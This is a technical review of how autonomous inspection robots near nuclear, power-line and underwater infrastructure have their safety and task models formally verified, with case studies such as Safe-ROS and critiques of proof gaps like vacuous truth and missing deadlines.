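# Verifying the safety and task models of autonomous inspection robots near critical infrastructure

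## Inspection robots, their safety and task models, and the bounds they must keep

An autonomous inspection robot travels through or around a structure, gathers images and measurements, and chooses most of its own movements. Operators send these robots where people would face radiation, long drops, deep water or foul air. Ground robots drive through nuclear stores and tunnels, drones fly around pylons and turbine blades, and underwater vehicles follow pipelines, cables and mooring chains. Verification means showing that a robot meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether those requirements are right for the real job.

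*An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) draws on the experience of three British research hubs that worked on nuclear, offshore and space robots. It orders the problem by how much control a person has. Under remote control, a distant person makes every decision, often slowly and with a poor view. Under supervision, the person marks a target and the robot finds its own way there. Under full autonomy, software must also deal with events that nobody listed in advance, such as when a robot checking barrels of nuclear waste finds a spreading puddle that may be a leak or may be water. Each increase in autonomy recovers some of the efficiency lost under remote control but also removes the human who would have caught a mistake, so Fisher and colleagues want much stronger verification as autonomy grows.

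### What can go wrong beside the asset

Unlike a driverless car, which mainly endangers people, an inspection robot mainly endangers itself and the structure it inspects, because it often works in places that people avoid.

Fisher and colleagues point out that using a robot in a nuclear plant introduces a new hazard. A wrong decision or a misread sensor could send the robot into vital equipment, and the damage could endanger people elsewhere in the facility. A trained person is less likely to make this error. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a drone for inspecting mines, where satellite positioning does not work and a collision could, at worst, cause a fire or an explosion.

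The first problem for a drone near a live power line is detecting it. Power lines are thin and almost featureless, so cameras miss them and pilots on the ground misjudge the distance. Malleo and Ebeido (2026), in *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance*, describe consequences ranging from a harmless bump to a crashed drone, damaged infrastructure and a disrupted power supply.

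*LOTUSim-Energy* (2026) lists inspecting the mooring lines and tendons of floating wind turbines among the jobs for underwater vehicles, which carry sonar, ultrasonic probes and cameras. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, warn that errors on such missions endanger the inspected system as well as an expensive robot. Many of these vehicles also trail a cable tether, which can loop around the structure under inspection and trap the vehicle. *REACT* (2025) aims to prevent this with a planner that limits the tether's length.

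The 2021 overview covered only robots that inspect without contact, but later work includes robots that touch the asset. *Model-Based Real-Time Pose and Sag Estimation of Overhead Power Lines Using LiDAR for Drone Inspection* (2025) concerns drones that land on live conductors and roll along them, and includes a test at a 315-kilovolt line. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes underwater robots that pinch the poles of a pier with a gripper to test their soundness. A safety requirement to keep away from the asset is not enough for such robots.

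### From the sensor to the motor

The nuclear inspection robot that Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis built for *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses a laser scanner to navigate between inspection points. The scanner measures distances to everything around the robot and produces a cloud of points. One program flattens the cloud into a two-dimensional scan. Another compares successive scans to estimate how far the robot has moved, and a third matches the scan against a stored map to estimate the robot's position. A planner uses this position, the scan, the map and the next inspection point to compute a path around obstacles, then issues a velocity command that sets the robot's forward and turning speeds.

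That command first goes to the interceptor, a small program between the planner and the motors. Meanwhile, a separate program reads the same scan and looks for the nearest obstacle. If it finds one within five centimetres, it sends a stop request, and the interceptor replaces the planner's command with a velocity of zero. Otherwise, the interceptor passes the command through unchanged.

The task model is the part of the software that perceives, plans and acts to complete the inspection, and it includes everything from the scan to the velocity command. The distance rule and the interceptor form the safety model, which checks whether behaviour is safe and restricts or overrides the task model. Either part may contain learned components. For example, Farrell and colleagues discuss an underwater pipe-following vehicle in which neural networks pick out the sonar image features that the rest of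 the task model relies on. A safety model can be a fixed rule or a network trained to detect danger.

The general pattern goes back to the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety conditions are threatened. The baseline's simplest response is to stop, but it can also adjust commands, as on the drone that Malleo and Ebeido flew near power lines. The drone's safety model uses data from six radars. It takes the velocity requested by the pilot or autonomy software, adds a sideways correction for each wire detected, and caps the result at the requested speed. At high speed, the drone brakes fully if a wire is inside its braking distance. At very short range, it backs away. In field tests on a decommissioned line, the forward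 radar typically detected the wires from more than ten metres away, far enough to avoid them at ten metres per second.

A drone in gusty wind cannot park, and even a wheeled robot can stop in a bad place, such as next to the hazard. The choice of fallback therefore also needs justification.

Information can also get lost between one program and the next. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) trace information from sensors through perception and planning back to physical action, and argue that uncertainty can drop out at every boundary. A perception network may report "container, two metres" without including how uncertain the reading was. A good benchmark score for that network therefore does not establish that the whole machine behaves well, and the safety model should depend as little as possible on the task model's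 representation of the world. Abeywickrama and colleagues report a workshop that included representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The evidence participants called for includes tests demonstrating that the AI and the safety system are independent.

The task model and the safety model are running software, whereas a verification model is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, which an analyst writes or extracts from code so that a tool can examine it. For example, the running software computes "too close" from a stream of noisy distance readings, but a verification model may represent it as a single true-or-false variable. As Leahy, Asgari and colleagues explain in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), engineers often cannot formally verify a complex system directly, so they verify a model of it that they have tried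 to make preserve the characteristics that matter. A proof about the verification model applies to the robot only as far as the model is accurate. Fisher and colleagues remark that for distant or hazardous sites, nobody knows exactly how inaccurate it is.

### Three forms of acceptable bound

"Safe" by itself gives an engineer nothing to check. An acceptable bound does: it is a stated limit on behaviour.

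The simplest bound is an absolute rule. In *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV on an Unmapped Transmission Tower* (2026), a pylon-inspection drone uses the coordinates of the neighbouring towers to set up bounding volumes that keep it out of the air between pylons, where the conductors hang. A single entry into that space breaks the rule, regardless of how many flights have succeeded.

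A bound can also limit the probability of a bad outcome per mission, such as damage to the asset in at most one patrol in ten thousand. This suits operators who plan by mission, but the figure means little without the mission's length and conditions.

The remaining form is a failure rate, which engineers count either per hour or per demand. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming this figure with road data would mean running an unverified system for a very long time. Engineers therefore break the figure down into reliability requirements for the sensors, the actuators and the control system, and they must verify the breakdown too. For a function that acts only when needed, the rate per demand is the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure on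 demand.

Industry has a common scale for these rates. The international standard IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the numbers:

| Integrity level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
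|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand column applies to functions that face at most one demand a year, such as a household smoke alarm. The hourly column covers functions that act more often or that keep the equipment safe continuously as part of normal operation. The two columns are related because the rate of hazardous events is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on each demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reverses this relation to find the failure probability that a low-demand function must achieve, given the demand rate and the tolerable hazard rate.

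### A robot in a nuclear store

Picture a four-wheeled robot that works in a store for nuclear waste. Once a day it leaves its charging station, drives to four inspection points along the container racks, photographs the containers at each, and drives back. The patrol takes an hour. A planner, a localisation program and an image-recognition network make up its task model. Its safety model stops the motors whenever the laser scanner reads an obstacle nearer than 50 centimetres. The mission resembles the one in Safe-ROS, but the numbers are invented. The operator sets three bounds:

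- The robot never comes within 20 centimetres of a container.
- At most one patrol in 10,000 ends with the robot touching a container.
- The stop function fails on at most one demand in 1,000.

These bounds depend on each other. Suppose the planner steers too near a container once in ten patrols, the robot then fails to stop once in 1,000 times, and a failed stop always ends in contact. The chance of contact per patrol is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000, which only just meets the limit. If a software update makes the planner steer too near a container twice as often, the patrol exceeds its bound even though the safety model hasn't changed.

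The integrity levels show the same dependence, so an hourly bound has to be defined in either driving hours or calendar hours. This stop function faces some 36 demands a year, so the hourly column applies rather than the low-demand column, where one failure in 1,000 demands would sit on the border between levels 2 and 3. With one demand per ten hours of driving and one failure in 1,000 demands, the function has 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per driving hour, ten times the upper limit of level 1. Counted in calendar hours, with the robot parked for 23 of every 24, the rate falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within level 1.

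The absolute rule that the robot must never come within 20 centimetres of a container also depends on the scanner, the computer and the brakes working as assumed. If the stop function fails, the robot can come that close. The probabilistic bounds limit how often the assumption fails.

### The basic tools of verification

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing what happens over time. Its basic operators include "always", written G, and "eventually", written F. The stopping requirement becomes G (too close → F stopped), which means that whenever the robot is too close, it is stopped at that moment or a later one. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that stops an hour later satisfies it. The 20-centimetre rule is G ¬(within 20 cm), and a probabilistic version of the logic can express the patrol bound as P ≤ 0.0001 [F contact]. Farrell and colleagues separate safety properties,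 under which something bad never happens, from liveness properties, under which something good eventually happens. The distinction matters because a robot can satisfy every safety property in the store without doing any inspections, simply by never leaving its charger.

A Markov chain describes behaviour as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. For the store robot, each of the five legs of the patrol (four outward, one home) could carry a 2% chance of entering the state "too close". From there the robot moves to "stopped" with probability 0.999 and to "contact" with probability 0.001. Over five legs, the chance of contact is just under one in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues use a continuous-time version, in which moves have rates and the chance of leaving a state within time t is 1 − e^(−rate × t). It is a strong assumption that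 only the present state matters. If a low battery makes the robot drift, the state has to include the battery level, or the model will leave out that effect.

Model checking automatically examines every behaviour that a verification model allows, against a property in temporal logic. If the property fails, the tool returns a counter-example, which *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes as the sequence of states that led to the violation. An engineer can replay this sequence to find the fault. The number of combinations to check grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Five legs, an obstacle near or not, the robot moving or not, and a stop request present or not make 40 combinations. Ten battery levels raise that to 400, and a second identical robot to 160,000. Analysts therefore simplify the model, which again raises the question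 of how faithful it is. When the model is a Markov chain, a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that the property holds and compares it with the bound.

Reachability analysis deals with quantities that vary smoothly, such as position and speed. It computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, then checks whether that set avoids the unsafe states. Suppose the store robot travels at up to 0.5 metres per second, its scanner errs by up to 5 centimetres, and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to act. In the worst case, the robot is already 45 centimetres from the container when the scanner reads 50. It travels another 10 centimetres during the delay and 12.5 more while braking at 1 metre per second squared, so it stops 22.5 centimetres from the container and keeps the rule. If a wet floor halves the braking, it stops at 10 centimetres. Real tools reason this way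 over many variables at once and usually compute a set somewhat larger than the true one. If this larger set avoids the unsafe states, the robot does too, but an overlap may mean either that the danger is real or that the calculation is too coarse.

The probabilities above were given as single, known numbers, which never happens in practice. Whether an obstacle stands in the aisle on a given day is a matter of chance. This is aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of study removes it. The stop function's true failure probability has a definite value that the engineer does not know. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks with evidence. If tests show only that the value lies between 0.0005 and 0.005, the chance of contact per patrol lies between one in 20,000 and one in 2,000, and nobody can tell whether the robot meets its bound. Zhao and colleagues object to using single estimates in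 such calculations for this reason, and add that the mathematics can amplify an error in the input. A hazard missing from the chain is a worse problem, because no interval around a parameter will cover it. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model aspects of an environment that they do not know about.

### Kinds of evidence

No single verification method covers the whole store robot. Fisher and colleagues found that model checking is used mostly for rule-based decision software. For neural networks, they list formal analysis, software testing and statistical methods, each with its own gaps. They recommend using different techniques on different parts of a robot, and several on the same part so that one can expose another's errors. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, must then combine results on different questions.

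Proof checks whether every behaviour of a verification model obeys a rule, for instance that a stop request always leads to zero velocity. Calculation takes failure rates as given and uses them to work out how likely a whole patrol is to stay within its bound. For a learned component, formal analysis of the neural network checks whether any input within a stated range can produce an unacceptable output, such as labelling an image of a container as clear floor. Statistics gives the failure rate that a sample of runs supports, and the level of confidence, provided that the sample resembles the conditions of use. Trials and operation test whether the actual robot, on the actual floor, behaves as assumed in the verification models.

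## Proving that a rule-based safety model does what it should

A fixed rule is the easiest kind of safety model to prove things about, because it has no trained weights, makes few decisions, and usually has a purpose that an engineer can state in one sentence. The Safe-ROS study shows how much can be proved about such a rule. Benjumea and colleagues started with a one-sentence purpose in plain English, implemented the rule on a robot that drove around a laboratory, and published the key code.

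The "ROS" in the name is the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of software that passes messages between a robot's programs. Benjumea and colleagues focused their proofs on the safety model, a deliberately tiny program that monitors the rest of the software. Engineers in the nuclear and process industries call such a component a safety instrumented function. Benjumea and colleagues did not try to verify ROS, nor did they verify the planner and the localisation program, which use probabilistic methods and occasionally produce an unsafe movement.

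### From an English sentence to a formula

The inspection job comes from a British nuclear site. Taylor and Benjumea, in *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, describe a room of radioactive material where the robot must regularly take high-quality images of specific locations. They expect the room to be unpredictable and think it unlikely that anyone will have a complete map of it in advance. An earlier hazard analysis had produced safety requirements for this job. Benjumea and colleagues took one of these, that the robot should keep a safe distance from obstacles, and made it precise by requiring the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

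They then entered the rule in the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which accepts a restricted form of English with fixed slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. They wrote, roughly, "whenever too close, the agent shall satisfy stopped", and left the timing slot at its default, "eventually". FRET translated this into G (too close → F stopped), the same stopping formula as in the store-robot example.

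The formula is weaker than the requirement because it omits the word "immediately". Benjumea and colleagues explain that their model checker cannot express time limits, and they leave real-time properties to future work.

### Checking the agent

The safety model is an agent written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals. A belief is a stored statement that may be false. The agent's only plan is to perform the action "stop moving" when it gains the belief "too close", and then add the belief "stopped". Separate Java code supplies the belief "too close" when the smallest distance in the laser scan is under 0.05 metres.

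The researchers checked the agent with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that runs the agent program itself along every path its inputs allow. Most model checkers examine a separate description of the program, which may contain translation errors. AJPF avoids that risk for the agent, but it cannot process real laser scans because their possible values are practically endless. The researchers therefore replaced the robot's surroundings with a verification environment, a short program that gives the agent randomly chosen beliefs while AJPF explores every possible choice.

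Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example of an error that verification can catch. An agent has two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. The obstacle and the path can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. If both are present and the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, the agent follows the path when it should stop. According to Dennis, the method typically finds errors of this kind, where several things happen at once and the programmer has not properly specified which matters most.

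AJPF confirmed that whenever the Safe-ROS agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent has only one plan, so it cannot prioritise plans wrongly, and the check was never likely to uncover much. Benjumea and colleagues admit that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's job, but they wanted to demonstrate a workflow that could later handle more complex behaviour.

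### Proving that a stop request wins

The agent's request takes effect only if the interceptor lets it override the planner. The running interceptor is written in Python, but for the proof Benjumea and colleagues rewrote its core logic in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what must be true when each routine finishes. Dafny turns these statements into logic problems and passes them to an automatic solver. A successful proof covers every possible input to the routine, which testing cannot do.

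The interceptor has three routines, each with its own proof obligation:

- When the interceptor starts, no stop request is in force.
- When a message arrives on the stop channel, the stored request takes the value of that message, true or false.
- When a velocity command arrives, the output is zero velocity if a stop request is in force, and the unchanged command if not.

Dafny proved all three automatically. The last is the most important, and it also rules out the opposite fault, in which the interceptor blocks or alters commands when nobody has asked for a stop.

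This is a stronger result than the agent check, but it applies to the Dafny version. In that version, a stop message only changes a stored value, and the zero velocity goes out when the planner's next command arrives. If the planner sends ten commands a second, this delays the stop by at most a tenth of a second. But if the planner sends "forward" and then crashes, no next command comes, and the robot halts only if something else, such as a time-out in the motor controller, cuts the power.

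It is also unclear how the robot restarts after a stop. Benjumea and colleagues write that normal driving resumes once no new stop signals arrive. In the Dafny version, however, a stop request stays in force until a message with the value "false" replaces it, and the printed agent code sends only "true". Either the running software has a release mechanism that the proof leaves out, or the robot stays stopped after its first stop. A release mechanism would need its own proof, because releasing the stop too early would let the planner drive the robot on towards the container.

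### Tests in simulation and in the laboratory

Benjumea and colleagues first ran the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. It came too close to walls and objects so often that they had to adjust the planner to keep its paths out of unsafe regions. Even then, the safety model intervened several more times. They take this as evidence that the safety model is both effective and necessary, which seems fair. The interventions are also a reason for concern about the task model, since every extra demand on the stop function uses up some of the bound per patrol.

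In the laboratory, a real robot drove among cones and barrels. Benjumea and colleagues moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions before the run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case. These tests are the only evidence in the study involving a real scanner, real message delays and real brakes. But the researchers do not report the number of runs, the speeds or the gaps left between robot and obstacle, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate or a safety margin.

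The two sets of tests also took place in different settings. *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), a University of Manchester project outline from the same group, notes that the simulation represented a waste store while the hardware ran in the laboratory. It proposes simulating the laboratory, an irregular room with two pillars and several desks, so that researchers can compare the same task in the simulated and real rooms.

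### When a formula is true for the wrong reason

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that whenever the fire alarm sounds, the store robot leaves the building. If the verification model contains no fire alarm, the property holds whatever the robot's code does, because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and a model checker will normally report it as an ordinary success.

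The verification environment that Benjumea and colleagues print has this problem. Its routine for supplying beliefs starts with an empty set, randomly either adds the belief "stopped" or adds nothing, and returns the set. It never adds "too close", and neither does the agent's plan. With this code alone, the agent would never believe that it was too close, its only plan would never run, and the formula would hold vacuously. The check would still succeed if a programmer changed the plan to "speed up".

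The check may not have been empty when the researchers ran it, since they label the listing a snippet and the full code may supply the missing belief elsewhere. The formula would very probably hold even with the belief included, because the agent has one plan and nothing to interfere with it. But the printed evidence does not show that the rule was ever tested.

With little extra work, an engineer can check that the condition in an "if" property can occur. The engineer runs the model checker on a statement that should be false, in this case that the agent *never* believes it is too close. If the environment can produce that belief, the checker returns a run in which it appears. If the checker instead proves the statement, the main property holds only because its condition never occurs, and the proof gives no evidence of how the agent would act on the belief. A safety case that relies on an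 "if" property should include the result of this second check.

Engineers also leave inputs out on purpose, because each extra one multiplies the cases to check. Dennis describes a cruise-control agent that can receive four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Checking one property against every combination took 4,906 states and about 32 minutes. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe reduced this to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

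Next they removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. The altered program violated the property in the full environment but still satisfied it in the restricted one, because the restricted environment contained no unsafe drivers. To address this, they used a runtime monitor, a program that checks the real surroundings against the assumptions of the proof and raises a warning when one is broken. In a motorway simulator, the monitor raised a warning when the driver accelerated at the wrong moment.

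### Belief, command and motion

An obstacle has to set off a chain of events before the robot comes to rest. The Safe-ROS evidence for each link is different:

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An object close to the robot produces a short distance reading | Tests |
| A reading under 5 cm gives the agent the belief "too close" | Tests; the verification environment replaces this code |
| The belief makes the agent request a stop | Tests, and model checking of a weaker property |
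| The request turns velocity commands into zero | Tests, and a Dafny proof about a rewritten version of the program |
| The zero command brings the robot to rest before contact | Tests |

The property in the third row is weaker because it concerns only beliefs. The agent adds the belief "stopped" right after issuing the stop action, and the printed code does not check the wheels. The belief therefore means only that the agent has requested a stop. If an engineer deleted the action "stop moving" from the plan but left the line that adds "stopped", the property would still hold even though the robot no longer stopped.

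The researchers could have used AJPF to check a better property: whether the agent eventually performs "stop moving" once it believes it is too close. Dennis notes that AJPF's property language covers an agent's actions as well as its beliefs. This property would tie the agent check directly to the request that the interceptor receives. The proof would still not cover the robot's motion, and Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators.

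The agent's belief "too close" may not match the robot's real distance from an object, and neither proof would have exposed the mismatch. The printed code compares the smallest range reading with 0.05 metres, but a laser scanner measures distance from its own position. If the scanner sits 20 centimetres behind the front bumper, an object 5 centimetres ahead of the bumper reads as 25 centimetres away, and the agent receives no warning. The robot did stop in the laboratory, so the version used there presumably corrects for this offset or has a different threshold.

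A robot travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a distance of v × t + v² / (2a) to stop. For illustration, a robot (not the Safe-ROS one) moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, travels 5 centimetres during the delay and 6.25 centimetres while braking, about 11 centimetres in all.

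With a threshold of 5 centimetres, this robot hits the obstacle at full speed, just as its brakes begin to act. Every proved property still holds, because the agent requests a stop, the interceptor sends zero velocity, and the robot eventually stops. To stop within 5 centimetres, the robot would have to drive no faster than about 0.29 metres per second, which leaves no margin for sensor error. The right threshold depends on speed, but neither the agent's rule nor the formula includes speed.

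Fixing this requires a property with a deadline, for example that a zero command reaches the motors within 0.1 seconds of a reading below the threshold. Other tools can express such properties. Dennis and co-workers used UPPAAL, a model checker for state machines with clocks, to check whether an automated vehicle joins a convoy in time. The result depends on assumed times for delivering messages and changing lanes. Benjumea and colleagues suggest a similar approach for their own agent. An engineer would still have to measure the delay and the braking on the real floor, and then justify combining the timing result with the agent proof, which is a separate problem.

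### When stopping is the wrong response

Benjumea and colleagues warn that even if the whole chain works, a robot that halts near a hazard may not be safe. A robot stopped beside a strong radiation source keeps absorbing radiation, and someone may have to go in to retrieve it. Taylor and Benjumea define a safety instrumented function as one that achieves *and maintains* a safe state, so the designer has to specify which states are safe in the particular room. Benjumea and colleagues list the definition of safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance among the parts missing from their safety argument.

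One improvement they propose is to have the robot return to a door, perhaps by following waypoints stored in the safety model. This would justify using an agent instead of a cut-off switch, but it would make the proof much harder. To drive the robot to a door, the safety model would need the robot's position and the locations of any obstacles, and in the present design that information comes from the unverified task model. The prototype already runs both models on one computer with one scanner, although Taylor and Benjumea state that safety systems must be physically separate and independent. A safety model that can navigate would need its own verified means of navigating.

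### An underwater vehicle that cannot freeze

The Last Response Engine, a safety monitor for an autonomous underwater vehicle, has more to decide than the Safe-ROS agent. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) includes the monitor as a case study and describes it as adapting its operation to safety-related conditions. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) modelled an underwater vehicle's safety controller in RoboChart, a graphical language in which engineers draw a robot's software as state machines with an exact mathematical meaning.

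Researchers proved that the Last Response Engine is free from deadlock, meaning that it never reaches a state with no possible next step. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs and finds many of the steps automatically. Yan and colleagues explain how Isabelle can automate this kind of proof. A simplified version of the state machine consists of variables, conditions that the variables always satisfy, and operations that change them. The proof method derives a condition under which the machine can never deadlock, and Isabelle's automatic tools can typically prove that this condition holds. Because Isabelle works symbolically and does not check states one at a time, the variables can be real numbers, such as a distance in metres.

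Suppose a monitor in "caution" mode switches to "avoid" if an obstacle is nearer than 5 metres and back to "normal" if it is farther than 10. The designer has forgotten to add a rule for distances in between, so at 7 metres no operation can run and the monitor freezes with an obstacle close by. An attempt to prove freedom from deadlock would fail and lead the designer to the gap. The check also guards against misleading proofs of "never" rules, which a frozen model satisfies by doing nothing.

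If the designer repairs the gap but mixes up the modes, the monitor returns to "normal" when the obstacle is nearer than 5 metres and otherwise stays in "caution". This version is free from deadlock because it always has a next step, but it returns to "normal" just as the vehicle is about to hit something. Freedom from deadlock shows that the monitor can always do something, but not that it will do the right thing or do it soon enough.

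RoboChart's tools can address some of them. Yan and colleagues describe assertions that compare a model's behaviour with a specification, with or without timing, and others about probabilities. An engineer could use these to check whether the monitor always enters "avoid" within a set time of an obstacle coming near. The result would apply only to the model, and Wei and colleagues insist that engineers must also argue, with some form of validation, that the model matches the real software and hardware.

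## Proving that the safety and task models work together

The store robot's planner and stop function can each meet its specification and still fail when combined. Suppose the camera has to be 45 centimetres from a container to read its label, so the planner sets the inspection point there, but the safety model stops the motors at 50 centimetres. The robot halts 5 centimetres short of every inspection point and never takes a photograph. If the planner then backs the robot away and retries the same approach, the robot stops and restarts until its battery runs low, even though every stop satisfies the stopping formula.

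Commands can also conflict. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a legged robot exploring underground in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. A bug in its state machine kept triggering the command to return home while the robot was under orders to keep exploring. From about 38 minutes into the mission, the human supervisor had to steer more and more often. At 54 minutes the supervisor gave up on autonomous exploration and set waypoints by hand.

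Radiation adds another kind of conflict, because a stop that prevents a collision can increase the dose.

An engineer who verifies the planner and the safety model separately will miss these faults. A single verification model of the whole robot could reveal them, but each part added to it multiplies the number of states.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

One way to keep the checks small is to give each part a contract, which consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, set out rules for combining such contracts. For two parts in a row, the rule has four premises:

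1. If the first part's input meets its assumption, its output eventually meets its guarantee.
2. The same holds for the second part.
3. The first part's output is the second part's input.
4. The first part's guarantee implies the second part's assumption.

It follows that if the first input meets the first assumption, the final output eventually meets the second guarantee. Premises 1 and 2 each concern a single part, and an engineer can establish each by whatever method suits that part. Premise 4 concerns how the parts connect.

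The store robot's contracts could look like this, using the speeds and distances from the earlier braking example:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A valid route | Speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s |
| Scanner | Clean lens, visible container | Readings are within 5 cm of the true distance |
| Stop function | Readings within 5 cm of the truth | It requests a stop while the container is still 45 cm away |
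| Brakes | A stop request at 45 cm or more, a speed of at most 0.5 m/s, a dry floor | The robot comes to rest at least 22.5 cm away |

The brakes need a timely request from the stop function and a moderate speed from the planner. If a software update lets the planner set a speed of 0.6 metres per second, the robot needs 30 centimetres to stop and comes to rest 15 centimetres from the container, within the forbidden 20 centimetres. The proofs about the scanner, the stop function and the brakes still hold, but premise 4 fails because the planner's guarantee no longer implies the speed assumed in the proof about the brakes. Enforcing the speed limit in the safety model would be wiser, because the chain would then not depend on a planner that may be learned.

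Luckcuck and colleagues have a separate rule for parts with several inputs, such as the brakes here. The rule assumes that an output persists once it exists. A brief stop request that expires before the next velocity command arrives would violate that assumption. Their rules also guarantee only that things happen "eventually", so the store robot's contracts would need deadlines.

They also exclude circular contracts. For example, if the store robot's planner guarantees to back away once the safety model releases the stop, and the safety model guarantees to release the stop once the robot has backed away, both satisfy their contracts but the robot never moves again.

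Luckcuck and colleagues applied the method to a rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store and heads for the exit when radiation is dangerous. They divided the software into four parts: they reviewed the localisation code by eye, tested navigation in 47 simulated runs, model-checked the decision-making agent, and proved the radiation classifier correct by hand. They then derived a property of the whole system from the contracts: if the rover has a unique position estimate and a valid radiation reading, the agent's guarantee eventually holds.

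The evidence supporting that derivation is uneven. In the navigation runs, the rover ended on average 21.4 centimetres from its goal. Luckcuck and colleagues had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that navigation met its contract, but the contract has to hold on every run, and the worst run ended 43 centimetres away. (They give a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which is impossible with such a wide range over 47 runs. Four centimetres would fit.)

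Two of the agent's printed guarantees also clash. One requires the command "inspect" whenever the rover is at a waypoint it has not inspected, and the other requires "move to the exit" whenever the radiation status is orange or red. When both conditions hold, no single command satisfies both guarantees. The model-checked properties avoid this clash because they require an inspection only when there is no danger, so the program itself may well be fine. But the composition rule would not have exposed the problem, because it tests whether one guarantee implies the next assumption, and in logic an impossible guarantee implies anything. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore restrict their rules to parts already verified against their contracts.

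### Proofs about the task model's decisions

It is hard to write a contract for learned perception, but the part of a task model that chooses the next action is often a set of explicit rules. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet checked the rules of a real pylon-inspection drone that had already flown. Sixteen variables describe the drone's situation, such as whether it is flying, whether something blocks its path and whether the radio link is stable. The rules select from 17 actions for each of the 221,184 possible combinations of their values.

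Dinh and Holvoet wanted to show that the drone lands only in predefined zones, never flies without permission, always notifies the operator of certain faults, and eventually completes a normal inspection. They started each check with no assumptions, so any variable could take any value at the next step. Each time the model checker found a counter-example, they added an assumption that excluded it and ran the check again, until the property held. One such assumption is that the drone changes location only while flying.

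Only two of five model checkers handled the full set of rules within the 20-minute limit. NuSMV, which represents large groups of states with compact formulas, needed less than a second per property. Alloy needed up to four seconds, but it searched only for counterexamples of at most 50 steps.

The list of assumptions is as valuable as the proofs. The drone cannot notify anyone when the radio link is dead, so the list includes an assumption that the link is never lost. Dinh and Holvoet also assume that the drone always reads its state variables correctly. These assumptions must be dealt with elsewhere, either in the safety model or by the engineer who tests the sensors. Adding assumptions until a property passes is also risky, because assumptions that contradict each other make every property pass vacuously.

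A second example is *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Aubard, Quijano and colleagues, 2024), which organises an underwater vehicle's decisions as a behaviour tree. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the software runs through repeatedly in a fixed order. A fail-safe branch makes the vehicle surface if the battery is low or a restricted zone is near. Other branches make it search for the pipeline, track it and return to photograph it. A neural network detects the pipeline in sonar images, but the tree receives only the result, such as "pipeline lost".

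A tool called BehaVerify generates both the initial code and the verification model from one description, so the two have one less opportunity to diverge. Aubard and colleagues wrote a rule that the vehicle keeps station whenever the battery is low, and three formulas to ensure progress. The progress formulas apply when the vehicle is neither surfacing nor keeping station. One requires the vehicle to be searching with the pipeline lost, another to be tracking with the pipeline in view, and the third to be steering towards a position.

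As printed, these formulas cannot all hold during an active mission, because the pipeline would have to be lost and in view at once. Only a vehicle that surfaces or keeps station forever satisfies all three. Aubard and colleagues describe the intended behaviour as searching, tracking *or* inspecting, which requires a single formula that joins the alternatives with "or".

### Proofs about both models together

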